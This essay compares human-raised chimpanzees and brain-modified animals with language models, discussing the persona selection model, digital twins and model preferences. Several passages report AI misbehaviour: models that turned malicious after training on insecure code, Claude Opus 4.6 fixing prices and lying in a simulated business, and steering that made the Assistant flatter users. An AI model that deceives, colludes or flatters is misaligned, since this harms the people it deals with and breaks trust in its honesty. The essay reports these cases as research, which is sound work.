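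Herbert Terrace began a similar project with Nim in New York in 1973, and came to doubt that the signing was language. Nim learned about 125 signs and produced thousands of combinations, but over a year and a half the average length of his utterances stayed below two signs, while a child's sentences quickly get longer. Videotapes showed that he was often repeating what his teacher had just signed. The Gardners and Fouts blamed the teaching, since Nim had dozens of teachers and many of his lessons were in a small, bare room. They may be right that he could have done better, but no ape has learned to use grammar as an ordinary three-year-old does.

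The apes' manners, skills and attachments became more human, but their bodies and much of their temperament did not. Nim grew far stronger than his teachers and bit several of them, as chimpanzees in human homes often do when they approach maturity. The projects tested language and learning, and none set out to measure values. Fouts, who worked with Washoe for over thirty years and campaigns for chimpanzees, quotes a 1989 book on the sign language studies which denies that the studies were meant to find a way of "breathing humanity into the soul of a beast". He sees no gulf between human and animal minds, only a difference of degree.

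Studies of helping bear more directly on values. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that three young, human-raised chimpanzees would hand an adult human something he was struggling to reach, without a reward. Human toddlers did this too, and also helped with other kinds of problems that the chimpanzees did not help with. A year later Warneken and his colleagues found similar helping among wild-born chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary. Chimpanzees therefore don't seem to need a human upbringing to be helpful, although the sanctuary chimpanzees also knew people well.

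In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported on three bonobos with long experience of people. The bonobos watched someone hide a treat under a cup, and they pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when their human partner hadn't seen where the treat went. They apparently kept track of his ignorance. But they were asking for food, so the result is better evidence about what they understood than about whether they cared to inform him.

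### Human cells and genes in other brains

Other researchers have changed an animal's brain rather than its upbringing. In 2013 a team led by Steven Goldman and Maiken Nedergaard injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, the cells that support neurons and influence their signals. The human cells spread through the front of the brain. When the mice were adults, their synapses strengthened more readily and they learned faster in several tests, including a maze. Mice given mouse glia showed no such gain. Goldman told *New Scientist* that the animals were still mice and that the human cells made the mice's own neural networks more efficient.

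In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford reported transplanting small clumps of human brain tissue into newborn rats. The clumps grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere and responded when researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team then trained rats to lick a spout for water whenever light activated the human neurons. The human neurons helped trigger the licking, but the rats still licked to get water.

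Putting human gene variants into mice has also had limited effects. Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported in 2009 that mice with the human form of *FOXP2*, a gene important for speech, had longer branches on some neurons, explored less and made slightly different calls as pups. In later tests, these mice turned a new route through a maze into a habit more quickly. In 2021 researchers in Dresden reported that mice with *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans, had a larger neocortex, adapted better when a task changed and seemed less anxious. In separate studies published in 2025, a human variant of *NOVA1* altered the calls of mouse pups and adult males, and a human stretch of DNA called HARE5, which controls a nearby gene, made mouse brains about 6.5% larger.

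No mouse in these experiments became interested in anything that mice had previously ignored. The experiments came closest to changing what an animal cares about when they altered its anxiety and exploration. But being bolder doesn't make a mouse more like a human, since people differ in boldness as much as mice do.

Monkeys are a better guide than mice to what might happen to a chimpanzee. Arnason, in *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings*, thinks animals with human-like minds are more likely to come about than the machines that dominate the discussion. In 2019 a Chinese team reported on rhesus monkeys with the human version of *MCPH1*, a gene involved in brain growth. The monkeys' brains developed more slowly, as human brains do, but grew no larger. They did better than unmodified monkeys on a test of short-term memory, but only five survived to take it,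 so the result needs repeating.

To decide between Darwin and Kant, we would need animals that could reason as well as people, some raised by their own species and some by humans. If both groups came to share Joan's values, reason or a shared inheritance would be the likely explanation. If only those raised by humans did, they would have learned the values from their teachers. Gua, Viki, Washoe and Nim had a human childhood but not human intelligence. The mice had a few human parts, but neither a human childhood nor human intelligence. None of these animals could consider whether it ought to want what it wanted, which Darwin's bee does when it looks back on its brother's death.

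## Whether language models built from human writing behave as the writers do

A large language model can hold a conversation, which Gua and Viki never learned to do despite growing up in human homes. It is an artificial neural network that engineers train on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. It works very differently from a brain and has had no childhood or family. Like the replica made from Joan's letters, it extrapolates from human writing, but that writing comes from millions of people who disagree about a great deal.

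### From predicting text to a steady character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published through Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains how such a network comes to have a recognisable manner. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the actual next word, so the error is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.7 for 50%. A program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this throughout the collection of text.

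Predicting what people will write requires some model of people. In one story that a Claude model completed after this stage, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, the network has to represent what both characters want. Marks and colleagues call the characters it learns to simulate "personas".

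At this point the network can continue a sermon or a scam email equally well. In the next stage, called post-training, developers give it conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make their preferred replies more likely. Marks and colleagues think this mainly selects and refines a character the network could already simulate.

In a simplified version of their idea, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose the Assistant is at first equally likely to be candid or a flatterer, and that a candid speaker would give a certain blunt reply 80% of the time and a flatterer 40%. Each time the developers reward such a reply, the odds that the Assistant is candid double. After five examples the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. The model will then tend to be blunt about subjects that never came up in training, because a candid speaker would be.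 Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat training purely as this kind of updating.

Some surprising experiments support the view that language models behave like the people who write such text. When researchers trained models to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly plants flaws in code is more likely to be malicious, though writing bad code has no other obvious connection with that desire. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, the models didn't begin to express a desire to harm people.

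The character a model plays can be human even where this makes no sense. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. But models also make mistakes people rarely make, such as calling "3 + 5 = 8" incorrect and then correct in the same reply. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is simulating its character badly in such cases. They may be right, but their theory would be easier to test if they said beforehand which odd behaviour would count against it.

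If the theory is roughly right, a model's apparent values come from human writing, but developers decide which of the many characters in that writing the model will usually play. That character needn't resemble any particular writer.

### Imitating one person

Developers can also ask a model to play a real person. In an early attempt, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's writings, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, they asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five, the other four written by the model. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. People with no background in philosophy did little better than guessing. The model could write convincingly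 as Dennett, but Dennett had published his opinions for decades, and hardly anyone else leaves such a record.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate ordinary people with a language model. An automated interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the model then answered survey questions as each of them. In the original version of the study, the model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later. The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares it with simpler methods. Its main test uses 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

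Researchers call a model that imitates a particular person a "digital twin". The largest public dataset for making digital twins, Twin-2K-500, contains 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions each (*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, 2026). In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, measuring 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. They put the same questions to GPT-4.1 twins, each given one person's earlier answers.

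| Information about the person | Exact matches (Park and colleagues) | Accuracy (Peng and colleagues) | Correlation (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% (most common answer for everyone, without a model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Basic facts such as age, sex and politics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record (interview and surveys, or over 500 answers) | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | not measured | not measured |

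Peng and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so an answer one point off on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629. Giving the twins hundreds of facts about a person made them no more accurate, within the margin of error, than giving them 14 basic ones. The extra facts did help the twins' answers reflect differences between people, but the correlation was still low, at 0.197.

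Park and colleagues got better results. Their simulation predicted people's answers 92% as accurately as those people's own second answers did (72.8 ÷ 79.5). Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure, so it is more informative to compare the simulation with that baseline. The full record closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency.

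The newer model may explain part of the difference between the studies, but probably not all of it, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and did no better than with GPT-4.1. The studies also asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey asks about broad attitudes, which often come up when people talk about their lives. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Whether someone would share a particular article is harder to infer.

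### Why a good average can miss the person

Suppose researchers ask Joan and many other people how much they agree with five statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. The numbers here are invented.

| Statement | Average answer | Joan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a friend is wrong | 7 | 7 |
| I would stop to help a lost child | 6 | 6 |
| It is fine to read other people's letters | 2 | 2 |
| It is usually kinder to hide a bad diagnosis | 4 | 1 |
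| I would pay more tax to protect a salt marsh | 3 | 6 |

A twin that gives the average answer for everyone is wrong by 3 points on two of the statements, so its accuracy is

1 − (3 + 3) / (5 × 6) = 0.80.

Its answers also correlate at 0.63 with Joan's across the five statements, because she agrees with most people about theft, children and letters. But it would give the same answers for Alan, and it is wrong about the two statements on which Joan differs from most people.

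Better correlation doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from only their basic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but the second pair of answers correctly shows which person feels less in control.

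In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how well language-model twins capture the differences between people. They subtracted the average human answer from each person's answer and tested whether the model could predict the remainder. Across four datasets, its predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in that remainder. In all four, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

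Some of what was left might have been noise, which no twin could predict. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation was stable. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 55 were specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but cilantro less. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this specific part, but the model recovered about a tenth, so a twin would probably miss something like Joan's attachment to one marsh.

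A model is useful for a rough guess about a new question, because nobody knows the average answer until other people have responded. Defenders of twins can use this to argue that the comparison with average answers is unfair, but it doesn't support the claim that the model has captured an individual. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) proposes a similar standard, that a simulated person is worth using only if it beats a simpler predictor, such as looking up how people of the same age, sex and so on usually answer.

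The model recovered about 24% of the specific part on questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on the others. This fits the better results that Park and colleagues had with social attitudes. Training a model further on people's answers did not solve the problem. In one dataset, it raised the spread of the model's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the model then captured less than half as much of the specific part as before.

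### Consistent errors

Twins also make mistakes in consistent directions. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model with no information about anyone than to those of the person it was imitating. Twins were more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. Compared with the answers of the people they imitated, twins' answers also showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less objection to companies using algorithms to hire staff.

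Another common error is being too rational. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six newer models on the Twin-2K-500 data. When one outcome is more likely than another, the best strategy is to bet on it every time. All the models' twins did this, but only 30% of the people did. The twins also showed little omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in one scenario, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did. The models may weigh harms differently from people, or they may give the answer that textbooks recommend.

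Models sometimes reproduce a famous bias because their training data describes it. People tend to accept whichever option applies unless they opt out. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) repeated the work on two default-effect experiments, about organ donation and green energy, using twins that ran on the more recent GPT-5.4. The twins' estimates of the effect were still substantially biased.

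The result most relevant to values may come from five games that Park and colleagues had people play for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the full record had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. When people played again two weeks later, their own choices differed by only 0.21, so there was something stable to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Language models in general have a similar limitation, because engineers train them mostly on what people have written and much less on behavior that nobody wrote about.

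In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the replica made from Joan's letters. They gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers, and adding more posts didn't either. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale and often got those at the extremes wrong. When GPT-4 received someone's actual personality scores instead of the posts, its answers matched those scores much more closely, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So part of the difficulty was working out from the posts what the person was like. These were older models, and newer ones might do better.

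### What models choose for themselves

Researchers have asked whether a model's choices show consistent values when it isn't imitating anyone in particular. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single ranking could summarise their choices fairly well. Some rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others. In the same year Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that changing the format of survey questions could change the cultural values a model appeared to hold. Survey wording affects people's answers too, but a ranking from one type of question is weak evidence of a value until other types give the same result.

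A model can also act differently in practical tasks than in conversation. Anthropic trains Claude to be ethical as well as helpful, but Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations when it ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit. Some human managers do the same, so the model differed from decent people rather than from people in general.

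Marks and colleagues also looked for preferences outside the Assistant's part of the conversation. In their test, a user says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks the Assistant must do. One is a harmless calculation about dice, and the other is writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that assigned the dice task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The same general effect appeared across 50 variants. The version of the model with only pre-training usually gave the two results about equal chances.

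A fair coin would not favour the outcome involving dice, so post-training had changed more than what the Assistant says. The network might have preferences of its own. However, Marks and colleagues also found that trained models strongly resist producing certain kinds of harmful text in any setting, so the model may just have been avoiding words that led towards such text. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model usually prefers, would help to distinguish these explanations.

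### Role, character or conversation

These results are hard to interpret without deciding whose preferences they might be. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), distinguish the simulator, which is the network and the procedure for choosing its words, from the characters it simulates. They say that with a conversational system "it is role-play all the way down", so there is no true self behind the role. They add that if a system can send emails, the difference between taking an action and playing a character who takes it matters less. In a later paper, Shanahan considers systems that play a range of possible characters at once. On this account, it may not make sense to ask what the simulator itself values.

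Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe on the user's part too. Users can still learn facts this way, much as they can from a scientific instrument, without supposing that anyone has told them anything.

Marks and colleagues accept much of the role-play account but think one character, the Assistant, matters far more than the rest. They recommend predicting what Claude will do by reasoning about the Assistant as one would about a person, though they don't know whether that is enough. On one extreme view, the network is like an operating system with no aims, and all the goals belong to the character. On the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. They also describe a middle view, in which post-training leaves a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, if developers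 rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it might switch to whichever character held each user's attention, even though none of the characters wanted to keep users talking.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" so that people can discuss how a model behaves without first settling whether it has a mind. He argues that a user talks to a quasi-agent, a virtual thing tied to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or a particular computer. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the quasi-agent to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which persists even though computers in different places run it. On this view, two people who open separate conversations with Claude are talking to two quasi-agents with much the same quasi-desires, just as Joan and her copy next door are two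 women with the same values.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers's account focuses on the mechanics and avoids the more interesting question of experience. That is true, but Chalmers intends his terms to set such questions aside.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) go further and defend the idea that the characters may really have beliefs and desires. They reply to Jonathan Birch, who holds that characters exist only in the user's imagination, partly because several models may take turns producing a single conversation. They appeal to Dennett's idea of real patterns, since treating a character as having a mind helps people predict it. But on that view, a digital twin that predicted badly without its instructions and well with them would have a mind of sorts while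 it had them. Some people will take this as a reason to think Dennett's test is too easy to pass.

### Predicting a value and having it

Alan can predict Joan's candour, and so can a twin that gives the answer she would give about every diagnosis. Whether the twin is candid itself depends on what guides its own choices. Good imitation can't settle this, because when training rewards a behaviour, that behaviour is weak evidence of the mechanism behind it.

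Marks and colleagues report that models use the same internal features to represent characters in text and to play the Assistant. For instance, strengthening a feature that is active when people in a text flatter someone also makes the Assistant flatter users. Finding a representation of candour in a model therefore doesn't show whether the model is candid or can only describe candid people. To tell, researchers would also need to know which representations control the model's choices when nobody has asked it to play a character.

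To check whether the model's honesty depends on playing Joan, engineers could have the same model pass on test results to patients without mentioning her, and give it some reason to soften bad news, such as higher ratings from users. If the model stopped being honest, it had only been predicting Joan's honesty. If it stayed honest in many different settings, even when this lowered its ratings, its honesty would at least play the role that a value plays in a person.

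Another test is whether the twin's advice changes when Joan's views do. Suppose engineers keep her twin up to date with her letters, and at 59 she begins to write about candour as a form of pride. A system that predicts Joan should start recommending silence, because that is what she would now recommend, but a system that had come to value candour could report that Joan had changed her mind and still tell patients the truth, unless her reasons persuaded it. Today's twins would presumably follow the letters, since they are instructed to imitate her.

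The Assistant may also be partly a prediction. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training included no examples of German replies. People also grow into what others say about them, though an honest woman who hears that she is a liar can normally weigh the rumour against her own honesty. Developers could test whether a model's honesty also resists such claims by training an honest model on false reports that it lies and counting how many reports it takes before the model deceives a patient.
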